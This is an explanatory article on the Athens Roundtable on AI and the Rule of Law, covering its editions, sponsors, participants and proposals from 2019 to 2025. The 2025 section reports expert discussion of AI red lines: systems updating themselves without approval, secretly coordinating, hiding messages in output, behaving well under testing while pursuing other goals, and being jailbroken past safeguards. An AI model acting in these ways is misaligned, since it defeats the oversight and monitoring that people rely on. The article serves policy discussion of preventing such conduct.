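# The Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law

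## What the Athens Roundtable is, who runs it and who attends

The Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law is a yearly international meeting on the governance of artificial intelligence. It has met seven times since September 2019: once in Greece, twice online, and then in Brussels, Washington, Paris and London. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, organises it. Officials, lawyers, company staff, academics and campaigners take part. The meeting has no power to make rules, so any effect it has comes from its participants and the recommendations the organisers publish afterwards.

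The rule of law is the principle that public laws bind people, companies and governments alike, and that independent courts can enforce those laws. AI raises two problems for this principle. Courts, public agencies and law firms have begun to use AI, and the people affected need to know how a decision was made and be able to contest it. Companies and governments also build and use AI outside legal settings, where it may be unclear which law applies to them or who would enforce it.

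Speakers at the 2020 edition discussed both problems, according to *Digital revolution and legal evolution*, an article for the European Parliament's research service (Kritikos, 2021). They called "black box" algorithms, whose workings outsiders cannot inspect, unacceptable in legal decisions about people if the data might be biased and there was no clear chain of accountability. Eva Kaili, a Greek member of the European Parliament who then chaired its panel on science and technology (STOA), took a broader view of the rule of law. She said it would have to include preventing governments and big corporations from using AI to access citizens' sensitive personal data or manipulate their perceptions.

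### Founding and organisers

The first meeting took place on 20–22 September 2019 at a resort in Lagonissi, near Athens. Its programme, the Council of Europe's *Artificial Intelligence and the Rule of Law* (2019), sets out a weekend of working sessions for people in the legal field. Prokopios Pavlopoulos, then President of Greece, had a half-hour slot on the Saturday morning. Participants then reviewed current uses of AI in legal systems and legal practice, and compared the principles that several bodies had drawn up for them. After lunch they split into three groups, on evidence, policy and education, to work out how to put the principles into practice. More than 80 people attended, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trustworthiness of AI in Law Debated at International Roundtable* (2019). They debated how to make sure that AI tools work as intended and that the people who operate them are competent.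 Law firms were then buying such tools to save money and time.

Accounts of who founded the Roundtable differ. Its 2022 programme credits The Future Society and the European Law Observatory on New Technologies (ELONtech). Kritikos adds IEEE SA, the standards arm of the engineers' association IEEE. A 2023 press release mentions only The Future Society.

The Future Society is legally registered in the United States and Europe. In the 2022 programme, it said it aimed to make sure that AI systems are safe and aligned with fundamental values. It says it does this by looking for the institutional obstacles that keep policies from being carried out and bringing together people who can remove them. ELONtech was a looser body that called itself an initiative of law and technology professionals and researchers. It held its inauguration in June 2018 with a round table that Eva Kaili moderated, according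 to the European Business Review (2018). Kaili's sister Madalena (spelled Mantalena in the programme) was ELONtech's executive director.

ELONtech was a named co-organiser in 2021 and 2022. The Future Society announced the next edition in *The Fifth Edition of The Athens Roundtable to Take Place* (2023), where it presented itself as the sole organiser and omitted ELONtech from the founding, without giving a reason. ELONtech had by then told its unpaid advisers, in an email of 14 December 2022, that it was "obliged to curtail its operations". Politico obtained the email, according to *Eva Kaili's sister Madalena is trying to delete her company* (2023), a summary of Politico's report by the Greek news site ot.gr. Belgian authorities had arrested Eva Kaili five days before the email in "Qatargate", a corruption investigation involving Qatar and Morocco. She denied all charges through her lawyers,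 according to the encyclopedia article *Eva Kaili*.

Politico also pointed out, according to ot.gr's *Qatargate* (2022), that Eva Kaili hosted the 2022 edition at the European Parliament while advising ELONtech, which her sister Madalena ran. Madalena Kaili disputed how far her organisation's work overlapped with her sister's, and ELONtech said in a press release that it was not a legal entity and had received no funding.

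### The seven editions

Only the first edition was held in Greece. The second and third took place online, and the Council of Europe (2021), a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, was among the co-hosts of the third. The fourth had an afternoon session at the European Parliament and a second day entirely online. IEEE-USA's *The Athens Roundtable* (2023) invited people to attend the fifth in Washington or online. The Greek news site infocom.gr reported that the sixth was held at the Paris headquarters of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that sets policy standards. In *A collective effort for accountability in AI governance*, Niki Iliadis (2024) of The Future Society had invited a wider audience to follow that day by livestream. In *Facing the stakes of AI together* (2025), the organisers announced that the seventh would be held in person at the Royal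 United Services Institute, a defence and security institute in London, and livestreamed.

| Edition | Date | Place or format | Theme | Main partners | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20–22 September 2019 | Lagonissi, near Athens | AI in legal systems and legal practice | Debevoise & Plimpton, Microsoft | Over 80 |
| Second | 16–17 November 2020 | Online | Trustworthy adoption of AI, with a focus on law and compliance | STOA, UNESCO | Over 700 |
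| Third | 6–7 December 2021 | Online | AI policy, standards and benchmarking | UNESCO, Council of Europe, STOA, IEEE SA | |
| Fourth | 1–2 December 2022 | Brussels and online | Enforcing AI laws and carrying out international agreements | Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, European Parliament, UNESCO, OECD, Council of Europe | |
| Fifth | 30 November–1 December 2023 | Washington and online | Risks of foundation models and generative AI | UNESCO, OECD, World Bank, IEEE, Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | |
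| Sixth | December 2024 | Paris, with livestream | International coordination for accountability in AI governance | OECD, UNESCO, the French AI summit | |
| Seventh | 4 December 2025 | London, with livestream | "Facing the stakes of AI together: from shared concerns to joint action" | OECD, UNESCO | 140 |

The London figure comes from The Future Society's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026). The 2020 figure of 700 counts a different kind of attendance, because everyone took part online that year.

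The organisers' running totals are harder to interpret. Before the 2022 edition they counted more than 3,600 "stakeholders" from 120 countries since 2019, and a year later they counted over 4,000 across four editions, still from 120 countries. They published no definition with either number. About 80 people came in 2019 and some 700 in 2020, so if the totals measure attendance at the yearly meetings, the 2021 online edition must have drawn well over 2,000. Otherwise, the totals probably include registrations, viewers or other events.

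No eighth edition appears in news coverage up to early December 2026. Every edition since 2020 has taken place in November or December, so the eighth may still be to come, or it may have taken place without press coverage.

### From legal software to general-purpose AI

In the 2022 programme, the organisers set three goals for the whole series. "Better policies" meant making people aware of new AI laws and standards, and holding discussions to help courts, lawyers and compliance departments apply them. "Greater capacities" meant teaching judges, lawyers and policymakers about the risks of AI. "Stronger evidence" meant developing ways to measure AI systems, including benchmarks (standard tests whose results people can compare), so that citizens could make informed decisions about using them. The goals closely follow the three discussion groups at Lagonissi, which covered policy, education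 and evidence.

The organisers had two goals for 2025. They wanted to stress-test the current state of global AI governance, by asking which voluntary principles and regulations were working, and to explore new ways to coordinate internationally. Because these goals were for a single edition, they are more fairly compared with the four subjects of the 2022 meeting, which were trustworthy adoption, enforcement, international agreements and the measurement of AI. The 2025 goals still cover enforcement and international agreements, but they no longer include training for judges and lawyers, and neither mentions courts. What counted as evidence also changed, from benchmarks in 2022 to mainly the record of AI incidents (events in which an AI system causes harm) in 2025.

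In 2020 the speakers were still largely concerned with algorithms in legal decisions, though they also discussed AI weapons and the red lines, or absolute prohibitions, that critical uses of AI might need. The 2021 agenda covered civil liability, privacy and consumer protection, and still included training for judges. By 2022 the organisers had added a panel on "future-proofing" AI governance. Its questions included how laws such as the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, should deal with general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. The panel, which included Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, met on 1 December 2022, the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

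The whole 2023 meeting was about general-purpose AI. It dealt with the risks of "foundation models", an earlier name for much the same thing, and of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. In 2025 the plenary sessions covered the capabilities of the most advanced systems, their effect on children, and the geopolitics around them, and the afternoon was spent in two closed sessions on red lines and serious incidents. The series has kept its name, but "rule of law" now refers mostly to whether any law or international agreement can bind the companies that build powerful AI, and much less to how courts should use software.

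### Patrons, co-hosts and sponsors

The Roundtable gets its standing from Greek patronage. The Greek president, a largely ceremonial head of state, has been patron of every edition except the one in 2023, when the Greek embassy in Washington was patron. Patronage gives a small nonprofit a reason to write to ministers and heads of international organisations. It also gives Greece visibility; infocom.gr, for example, called the Paris edition an important opportunity to promote the country internationally. Greece's delegation to the OECD also contributed to the 2024 edition, and Greek ministers were on the programme in 2022 and spoke in Paris.

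International bodies contribute venues and speakers. The European Parliament provided the venue in 2022, and the OECD did in 2024. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has co-hosted or partnered on every edition since 2020. The Council of Europe's Secretary General was due to open the 2021 edition with welcome remarks. The London edition was an official preparatory event for the 2026 AI summit in India, part of the series of intergovernmental meetings that began at Bletchley Park in 2023.

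Law firms, technology companies and foundations have paid for hospitality, been named as partners or supporters, or supplied speakers. The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton hosted the first dinner at Lagonissi, and Microsoft and The Future Society co-hosted the second. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI at the Athens Roundtable 2025* (2025) describes a reception for speakers that the foundation hosted at the House of Lords. For 2022 the organisers named the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation as their partner. They listed Amazon Web Services (Amazon's cloud computing business) and the law firm Cravath as co-hosts alongside the European Parliament, and two more law firms and the Jain Family Institute as supporters. They did not publish the amounts contributed.

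Ten of the eleven backers that the organisers thanked in 2022 also had at least one speaker or moderator on the programme. The exception was the Jain Family Institute. The OECD and UNESCO were unsurprising participants, since their agreements were on the agenda. Amazon Web Services, which sells AI services, had a commercial interest in the subject of its panel, which was how the law should treat general-purpose AI. A European Commission director and a Czech deputy minister sat on the same panel, so officials could respond to the company.

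### Who takes part

The 2022 programme is the fullest record of who takes part, because it names all 55 speakers and moderators over the two days. Public officials and politicians were the largest group. They included Rebecca Kelly Slaughter of the US Federal Trade Commission, Alondra Nelson of the White House science office, and ministers or deputy ministers from Greece, France, Slovakia, the Czech Republic and Ukraine. The others included staff of international organisations, partners of law firms, academics, and people from advocacy groups such as the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI.

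The organisers announced a more American and more technical line-up for 2023. It included US Senator Richard Blumenthal, Dragoș Tudorache, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the AI critic Gary Marcus. The 2025 speakers included Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, Vikram Doraiswami, India's High Commissioner in London, Andrew Strait of the UK AI Security Institute, and Liam Booth-Smith of Anthropic. Several people are listed in more than one year. Vilas Dhar of the McGovern Foundation and Elham Tabassi, first of the US standards agency NIST and later of the Brookings Institution, are on the lists for 2022, 2023 and 2025.

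The Roundtable has few judges for a meeting on the rule of law. Two sitting judges spoke in 2022, Isabela Ferrari of Brazil and Lilian Itemba of Tanzania, in a fifteen-minute conversation near the end of the second day. Leaving aside speakers from international bodies, they were the only two of the 55 from institutions outside Europe and North America. The names published for 2023 and 2025 include no sitting judge, though the organisers announced Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN's expert on the independence of judges and lawyers, for London. Those later lists are selections, so a judge may have attended without being listed.

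The named speakers in 2025 included people from Africa and India, a somewhat wider geographic range than in 2022. The only person from a Chinese institution on any of the three lists is Yi Zeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who is on the 2023 list. No trade union appears on any of them. Of the companies that build the most capable models, only Anthropic had a named speaker in London, although The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026) mentions representatives of such companies among the 36 experts from 12 countries in one of the closed sessions. The Future Society lists the sectors that the 140 participants came from (government, industry, civil society and academia) but not how many came from each.

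## What the first six editions discussed and produced

The first six editions led to an online course for judges and two manifestos, and the organisers linked the sixth to a large public consultation. It is harder to establish what participants argued. A European Parliament official wrote up the 2020 debates, and the host university reported on those of 2023. For 2019, 2021 and 2022, the evidence is mostly programmes and announcements, which show what the organisers planned but not what anyone concluded.

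### 2019: from principles to practice

Several bodies had written principles for AI by September 2019, and the meeting at Lagonissi was about how to get courts and law firms to apply them. In the Council of Europe's programme, the session on principles began with general ones from the EU, the OECD and IEEE, then moved to two sets for legal settings. The first, the 2018 ethical charter of CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice, covers fundamental rights, non-discrimination, quality and security, transparency and fairness, and the user's control over the tool. The second, from IEEE, covers effectiveness, competence, accountability and transparency. The session's title mentioned "avoidance of adoption" as well as adoption, so the organisers had allowed for the possibility that a court should sometimes not use AI at all.

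The two sets of principles overlap a good deal, but CEPEJ's begins with the rights of the people before the court, while IEEE's first two principles concern whether the tool works and whether the person using it knows how. Bloomberg Law reported that participants debated those last two questions.

A court that endorses a principle such as transparency cannot check whether a vendor's product meets it until someone decides what would count as meeting it. The organisers divided this problem among three breakout groups, which had 90 minutes for "defining, achieving, and measuring success". The first group looked for sound evidence that an institution had put the principles into practice, and considered whether certification, accreditation or technical standards could help. The second covered the policy foundations, and the third covered the education of the people affected. Each group then had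 15 minutes to report and an hour of discussion with everyone else. The final session, on next steps, included "considerations for a report of proceedings".

The Jain Family Institute, an American research organisation, sent two staff members at The Future Society's invitation. The institute's account, *AI and the rule of law*, reports that conversation focused on where the proposed principles agreed and on the need to teach people about AI and the law. It mentions no agreed text. The institute planned to extend its own ethics teaching to judges, practising lawyers and law students, and was looking for partners among the other participants.

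### 2020 and 2021: when judges and lawyers should trust AI

The 2020 edition addressed the evidence group's problem. Courts and regulators were already introducing AI systems, and Kritikos argued that judges, lawyers and citizens needed sound standards and certifications to know when to trust these systems. The questions before the meeting were whether legal protections should be part of a system's design, what legal and ethical limits AI should have, and whether existing law was adequate.

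Speakers agreed that trust in a system should depend on thorough examination of whether it works and constant review of whether it is legally sound, especially in high-risk fields. They wanted closer scrutiny of decision-support software, including its transparency, its bias and the arrangements for holding someone accountable, and they discussed how to audit it for flaws. Several sessions covered training, on the grounds that people cannot use a right to an explanation, or challenge a decision made with AI, if they do not understand what the system did. These conditions are sensible but general, and Kritikos records no agreement on how accurate a tool must be before a judge relies on it, or on who should test it.

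The international organisations' representatives wanted the EU, the OECD, UNESCO and the Council of Europe to work together more closely on regulation, using everything from self-regulation to binding law. Eva Kaili called for a European legal framework comparable to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and for agreed measures of ethical AI. Carl Bildt, a former prime minister of Sweden, recommended that the EU work with UNESCO to make its ethical principles more specific. Several regulators complained that traditional regulation was too slow for the technology and suggested ethical impact assessments.

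A member of AEA-EAL, a European lawyers' association, took part in the roundtable. The association's report, *Athens Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence and the Rule of Law* (2020), describes a breakout session on how lawyers could reduce bias in AI systems. Participants also discussed online dispute resolution because the COVID-19 pandemic had made it more common.

According to an advance notice from the International Law Students Association (ILSA), the organisers of the 2021 edition planned two half-days on the regulations and standards then emerging in Europe and the United States. The breakout sessions, on liability, compliance, privacy and consumer protection, were aimed at practitioners. Participants were also to hear from the US standards agency NIST, IEEE and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC about benchmarks and technical standards for AI.

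During the Roundtable, judges discussed trust in more concrete terms at a separate session that UNESCO moderated at the UN's Internet Governance Forum. In the session's transcript, *AI and the Rule of Law in the Digital Ecosystem* (2021), Isabela Ferrari, a Brazilian federal judge who spoke at the Roundtable a year later, describes VICTOR, a tool that sorts appeals to Brazil's Supreme Court. The court hears an appeal only if it has wider social relevance. Court staff took 44 minutes to read a case file and sort the appeal, and VICTOR took about five seconds.

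Ferrari objected to two aspects of the court's test of VICTOR. The parties did not know that it had been used in their case, so they could not challenge its use. A civil servant had to approve each suggestion, but people tend to agree with a machine because its answer looks scientific, so the approval was a weaker check than it seemed. The same problem could affect any rule that relies on a human having the last word. Ferrari still supported such tools if courts could deal with their opacity and the risk of discrimination, because some Brazilian cases take 30 years, which she said was too slow to count as justice.

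### The three products in the 2022 programme

By 2022 the organisers had listed three projects from the Roundtable's working groups: an online course, a manifesto and a programme of benchmarks. The course is the most clearly documented of the three.

UNESCO's Prateek Sibal told the Internet Governance Forum that the idea for an online course on AI arose at the 2020 Roundtable. The partners in the course were UNESCO, The Future Society, the National Judicial College in the United States, the Brazilian research centre Cetic.br and IEEE. They announced it at the Roundtable, according to Bar and Bench's *UNESCO announces open registration for new online course on AI*, and it opened in March 2022. The course was free and had six modules, including one on algorithmic bias and the digital divide. According to IndiaAI, an Indian government portal, it was available in seven languages and had 20 speakers,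 including sitting judges of supreme courts and human rights courts, with examples from countries such as India, Brazil, Senegal and Kenya. The Open Society Foundations and a UNESCO fund for freedom of expression supported the course.

The course covered AI in the work of the courts and its effect on the rule of law. UNESCO (2022) made clear in the course leaflet that the course did not cover how AI changes the substance of the law, or whether legal doctrine needs to change in response. This left out many of the questions judges would soon have to decide. Benes Aldana, president of the National Judicial College, had raised some of them at the Internet Governance Forum, such as who is liable when a self-driving car kills someone and how defamation law applies to AI-generated speech.

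UNESCO says the course has reached more than 5,900 "judicial operators" (judges, prosecutors, lawyers and court staff) in 142 countries. This undated figure comes from *United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO)*, a European Commission page for justice professionals. "Reached" may only mean enrolled, and the page does not give the number who finished. UNESCO says its older programme for judges, on freedom of expression and the safety of journalists, has trained more than 36,000 people since 2013.

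The Commission still lists the course in its catalogue of training materials as the *UNESCO Massive Open Online Course*, and UNESCO has since produced a toolkit for training judges. In 2026, UNESCO launched a new free course on the same subject. Pingen (2026) reports in *Course on AI, Justice, and the Rule of Law* that UNESCO developed the new course with three parts of the University of Oxford and with EU support, and does not name The Future Society among the partners.

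The manifesto was the second of two. In *Democracy through law* (2021), Paul Nemitz, an adviser in the European Commission's justice department, traced the group that wrote the first, the Transatlantic Reflection Group, to a conversation he had with Konstantinos Karachalios, IEEE's director of standardisation. They founded the group in 2021 with Nicolas Economou of The Future Society and experts from both sides of the Atlantic. Its first text, *A Manifesto in Defense of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (2021), appeared that June. It urged American and European leaders to commit to coherent laws, put the public interest first and let democracy shape the digital economy. Over 125 people signed it, according to WU Vienna's project page, *Manifesto In Defense of Democracy and the Rule of Law*, which lists the Athens Roundtable as the funder.

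The second manifesto moved from how to write laws to how to enforce them. The group drafted it in seven online meetings between June and September 2022, according to the Carnegie Council's *A Manifesto on Enforcing Law in the Age of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2022), and settled the text in Rome that October. John Cabot University's *A Manifesto on Enforcing Law in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists the ten recommendations. Three are that governments should turn international agreements into national law, adopt new laws for AI, and prohibit uses that violate fundamental human rights. Several concern the means of enforcement, including standards and certification, better-equipped public institutions, AI tools for regulators, and a role in oversight for academics, civil society and the public. The group also recommended letting the public interest override intellectual property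 claims, sanctioning companies and executives that break the law, and creating a transatlantic observatory where people could report AI incidents.

When the manifesto on enforcement asked for new laws in October 2022, there was not yet much AI-specific law to enforce, because the EU's AI Act was still a draft. The manifesto's calls included prohibitions and incident reporting, the two subjects of the closed sessions in London three years later.

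Supporters could also sign the second manifesto, but neither the Carnegie Council nor John Cabot University says how many did. The 125 signatures are on the first manifesto. The *European Law Journal* published the second in October 2023 as *A Manifesto on Enforcing Law in the Age of 'Artificial Intelligence'*.

Much less is known about the benchmarks. The Athens Roundtable's 2022 programme mentions only "an ongoing program for interoperable AI benchmarks" and lists no tests, partners or users. Nicolas Miailhe, The Future Society's co-founder, had given an example at the Internet Governance Forum of what he wanted. In a civil case, each side may have to search huge numbers of electronic documents for evidence, and a large corporation can afford better software than a small firm. If both sides could measure their tools against the same open-source protocol, a judge could help them agree on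 a fair search, and the richer party would find it harder to use the process against the other. The programme does not mention any court trying this proposal. The organisers' announcement of the 2023 edition did not mention the benchmarks, so it is unclear whether the work continued.

### 2022: enforcing the AI Act

The 2022 edition opened with a panel on "the path towards an enforceable EU AI Act". The panel included two members of the European Parliament, Eva Kaili and Eva Maydell, as well as a Commission official and Katherine Forrest, a former US federal judge. They were to discuss the amendments proposed at the time and how the Act's red lines compared with those of UNESCO, the OECD and the Council of Europe. The organisers also asked how to enforce the Act so that it "recognizably impacts the life and liberty" of citizens. Nemitz then had twenty minutes to discuss the new manifesto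 with Rebecca Kelly Slaughter of the US Federal Trade Commission.

The next panel had to consider how the law should treat general-purpose AI models and how to divide responsibility for them "across the value chain", meaning the series of companies between the first developer and the final user. The draft Act sorted AI systems largely by use, with stricter rules for uses such as screening job applicants, but a general-purpose model has no single use. Its developer cannot foresee everything that customers will do with it, and a customer who builds a recruitment tool on it may not know how the developer trained it. If the law puts all the duties on either company, it may lack the information or control to carry them out.

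On the second day, speakers were to cover AI in defence, surveillance and human rights, international agreements, and the measurement of AI. One session was to cover how businesses could prepare for regulations that "largely remain in development" and might differ widely between countries. The programme lists the questions and speakers but doesn't record what the speakers said.

### 2023: foundation models and Congress

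The Washington edition took place a year after the release of ChatGPT. The Future Society had announced that participants would look for governance mechanisms to reduce the risks of models like it. The Elliott School of International Affairs' *IISTP Co-Hosts the Fifth Edition of the Athens Roundtable* (2023) lists the problems participants discussed: safety and security, generative AI in everyday consumer products, the growing power of large technology companies, geopolitical shifts, and the need for countries to coordinate. It gives no joint recommendations on foundation models. The proposals on record came from individual members of Congress.

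Five of them were featured speakers, according to GW Today's *Athens Roundtable on AI and Rule of Law Spotlights Ethical, Legislative Issues* (2023), published by the host university. Senator Brian Schatz had introduced legislation to label AI-generated content and to have a federal commission work out a regulatory structure for AI, as Congress had done for radio and television in the 1930s. Senator Amy Klobuchar was working with two Republicans and another Democrat on a ban on deceptive AI content meant to influence federal elections. Senator Richard Blumenthal pointed to social media, where he said Congress could have protected privacy and stopped companies from amassing power but failed to act.

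Labels and election rules deal with how people use a model's output. They would not require a developer to test a model before releasing it, or to withhold it if it proved dangerous. Of the proposals that GW Today describes, only the rules from Schatz's commission might have applied to the models themselves, and those had not yet been written.

### 2024: the consultation for the Paris summit

The sixth edition was about how countries could coordinate to hold those who build and use AI accountable. Infocom (2024) reported that the Greek minister for digital governance, Dimitris Papastergiou, told the meeting that Europe and humanity must not miss the opportunity AI offered. According to the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which sent a representative, the more than 100 participants were to propose objectives and deliverables for the AI Action Summit that France would host in February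 2025.

They could draw on the results of a consultation. The Future Society ran it with two French academic centres (the AI & Society Institute and a technology policy hub at Sciences Po), the French Digital Council, which advises the government, and Make.org, which runs online consultations. The French presidency was a partner. The insurer AXA and the consultancy Capgemini Invent supported the consultation, according to Make.org's *Launch of an Open Consultation to Engage Citizens, Academics, and Civil Society* (2024). Members of the public could post ideas on a website and vote on other people's, while academics, research institutes and civil society organisations could send written contributions. The Future Society led the expert part and heard from over 200 people on five continents.

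The public part ran from mid-September to 4 November 2024 and was based on a single question, which is also the title of Make.org's report, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024). The 11,661 participants submitted 575 proposals and cast 121,325 votes, or about ten each. Make.org accepted 502 of the proposals. It classed a proposal as consensual if more than 60% of votes were in favour, and as controversial if fewer than 60% were in favour and more than 15% were against. After removing borderline cases, analysts grouped similar proposals into 15 popular ideas and 9 controversial ones.

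Popular ideas included keeping AI under human control, restricting it to certain uses and sectors, and creating a worldwide or European ethics committee. Some participants wanted regular scientific reports on AI like those of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel. People disagreed about using AI to guide public policy and about making it free for everyone. A total ban on AI was also controversial, which under Make.org's rules means it had a fair amount of support.

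The voters chose to take part, so they were not a representative sample. They were also older than the general population. Based on the age bands on Make.org's results page, people aged 55 and over cast 53% of the votes but make up 42% of the population, while those aged 35 to 44 cast 8% and make up 15%. The population figures in Make.org's report come from France's statistics office, which implies that most voters were French. If so, the results are weak evidence of opinion elsewhere, although the organisers presented the consultation as worldwide.

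The Future Society drew five priority areas from the two parts:

- Global governance, with international scientific cooperation on AI risks and a real role for civil society and poorer countries.
- Shared safety standards, including a report card on whether AI companies keep their commitments and clear thresholds for oversight.
- AI education for everyone, with an emphasis on critical thinking, and an international task force on disruption to jobs.
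- Environmental sustainability, through a public ranking of models and mandatory efficiency standards.
- AI in the public interest, especially in healthcare, climate action and the fight against disinformation.

The Future Society's summary did not separate the experts' proposals from the public's or show how much support each had. Some of the five have a clear basis in the public vote. International scientific cooperation, for instance, is close to the idea of reports like the IPCC's. On education, the public strongly supported teaching people about AI's risks and biases, but was divided over AI courses in the school curriculum and over using AI to train teachers or assess students. A government could therefore cite the consultation in favour of AI education and still choose a policy that divided voters.

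## How the 2025 edition turned closed discussions into recommendations

In February 2026, two months after the London edition, The Future Society published a summary of the day and a report on each of the two closed sessions, which covered red lines and serious AI incidents. Both subjects came from work The Future Society had been doing in autumn 2025.

### The campaign, the workshop and the day in London

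On 22 September 2025, Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at a UN meeting. It urged governments to agree on international prohibitions for AI by the end of 2026 and to enforce them. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed it, according to the launch press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025). The Future Society organised the campaign with the French Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley.

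The signatories did not have to agree on where the lines should be. The campaign gives examples on its website, Global Call for AI Red Lines, but endorses none of them and leaves the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats. A background article on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, distinguishes bans on uses, such as mass surveillance, from bans on behaviours, such as helping to make a biological weapon. Bans on uses restrict the people who operate a system, while bans on behaviours require developers to build systems that refuse even when a user asks.

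The article also explains why such bans are hard to write. A red line has to be precise enough for someone to test whether a system would cross it. A tester can identify "autonomous self-replication", in which a system copies itself without approval. "Power-seeking" is much vaguer, because a system that acquires more computing power may only be doing what its user wanted. Developers would also have to prove that their systems comply. They probably cannot do this for many current language models, because nobody can fully trace why a model produces a particular output.

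The session on incidents came from a more technical meeting, an OECD expert workshop that The Future Society helped run in Paris on 14 November.

The morning panels in London were public. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, one speaker described the role that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, played in a cyberattack Anthropic had disclosed that November. Another warned that automated activity could start a bank run. In their summary, *Facing the stakes of AI together*, the organisers concluded that no country could deal with such risks alone. They recommended strengthening existing international bodies over creating new ones, and saw a useful role for "middle powers", countries with some influence but less than the United States or China.

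In the afternoon, 76 invited experts discussed red lines and 36 discussed incidents. The sessions lasted several hours and followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The Future Society's staff transcribed the discussions, anonymised the transcripts and analysed them with deliberAIde. People Powered's *Using AI during a participatory process, part 1* lists deliberAIde among platforms that summarise and classify participants' contributions. The organisers included ideas that had "gathered notable support" in the discussions, but did not define how much support was notable.

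### Seven areas for red lines

The participants in the red lines session came from 16 countries and included staff of the OECD, UNESCO, national AI safety institutes and companies that build the most capable models. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* groups their ideas into seven areas.

| Risk area | Prohibitions that participants discussed |
|---|---|
| Large-scale manipulation, psychological exploitation and children's safety | Encouraging self-harm; releasing systems with "superhuman persuasion"; generating child sexual abuse material |
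| Loss of control | Systems that update themselves without human approval; secret coordination between systems |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Giving instructions or information that help someone make such weapons |
| Cyber-offensive capabilities | Deploying models able to hide messages in ordinary output; giving unaudited models access to sensitive data |
| Autonomous control of critical infrastructure | Carrying out actions without human intervention |
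| Lethal autonomous weapons and military escalation | Attacking people without meaningful human control; launching nuclear weapons autonomously |
| Human rights and justice | Deciding criminal sentences; political surveillance; decisions that people cannot challenge |

An annex has eight rows because it lists children's safety separately. The last area in the table is AI in the courts, the Roundtable's original subject. Participants wanted a human to review any AI-influenced decision on a criminal sentence or taking a child from its parents, and wanted the people affected to be able to contest the decision.

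Only four of the areas come with recommendations: manipulation, loss of control, weapons of mass destruction and infrastructure. In the cyber area, the main risk participants identified was AI that finds and exploits unknown software flaws faster than defenders can respond. The two prohibitions listed there deal with hidden communication and access to data, so neither would ban such a system.

Critical infrastructure is one of the more complete cases. Participants saw a risk in letting an outside company's model directly control power grids, water systems, data centres or financial systems, because the model could redirect resources a country depends on, by accident or on purpose. They also worried about jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Prompts can be worded in almost endless ways, so no safeguard can block every jailbreak, and a power grid's operators may not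 notice that the model has stopped following its instructions.

The proposed red line would allow an advanced model to recommend an action but never to carry it out without human intervention. It would apply to critical infrastructure, large financial services and the computers the model runs on. An engineer could test part of this fairly easily by checking whether the model's output goes to a person or straight to a control system. But the organisers do not define "advanced", so it is unclear how much existing automation the ban would cover.

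To support the ban, participants recommended that governments require records of a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and a software bill of materials, which lists a system's components. Regulators could monitor the chain of thought for worrying changes. These records might expose a problem before it caused damage, but in the discussion of loss of control, participants pointed out that a model may behave well under testing while pursuing other goals, and that current monitoring may miss this.

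The requirement for human intervention could also fail in practice. Participants in the military discussion noted how hard it is to tell whether a person has reviewed a decision or just rubber-stamped it. Isabela Ferrari had made the same objection to the human check on VICTOR, the tool that sorts appeals to Brazil's Supreme Court.

The main obstacle for infrastructure was political. A country that is slow to bring AI into its infrastructure may suffer large economic and social losses, so its government may not want strict limits. The problem with self-improving systems was more basic, because any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary. Participants said that companies already use AI to improve AI and that the process is gradual. A regulator could still pick a threshold, but companies and governments could easily argue against it.

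### Existing law before a new treaty

The Call had asked for an international agreement within about 15 months, and the campaign's website lists a binding treaty among the means of enforcement. Participants in London broadly agreed that working through existing coalitions and laws was more practical. Governments were competing over AI and worried about their economies, so they were unlikely to accept binding international limits soon.

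Governments could write red lines into the conditions for buying or financing AI systems and into the rules for particular sectors. UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on trade law, could draft model laws for countries to adapt. Data protection, consumer protection and competition authorities could coordinate their enforcement under existing laws.

Several participants wanted to use existing treaties on weapons of mass destruction. Lawyers would ask international courts to interpret the biological and chemical weapons conventions as also covering AI help with such weapons. A newly negotiated treaty might be weaker. The approach would not work as well for self-improving AI, which no comparable convention covers. Participants thought any universal limit on self-improving AI would first require the United States and China to cooperate.

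Participants disagreed about autonomous weapons. Several preferred to work through existing UN talks, but others feared that non-democratic states would block those talks or weaken the result.

Participants widely agreed that countries should first set red lines and some basic commitments, and only then work on lasting enforcement. But many also warned that red lines would be merely symbolic if nobody could verify compliance, and under this plan there would be a period when nobody could. Participants hoped to make progress at the international meetings of 2026, from India's AI summit in February to the G20 summit in December.

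### A market of licensed verifiers

Participants strongly supported requiring independent outsiders to test models before release. They also wanted developers to make tamper-proof records of a system's training, abilities and limits, so that a company could not change its account later.

One way to organise the testing was an "Independent Oversight Marketplace". A government would decide which safety outcomes it wanted and how much risk it would accept, then license private bodies of experts as independent verification organisations. These would set technical criteria for meeting the government's requirements, test models against those criteria and give a seal of approval to those that passed. Failure would have consequences, possibly including the loss of an operating licence. The organisers cite UL Solutions, which certifies product safety, as evidence that such a system can work on a large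 scale.

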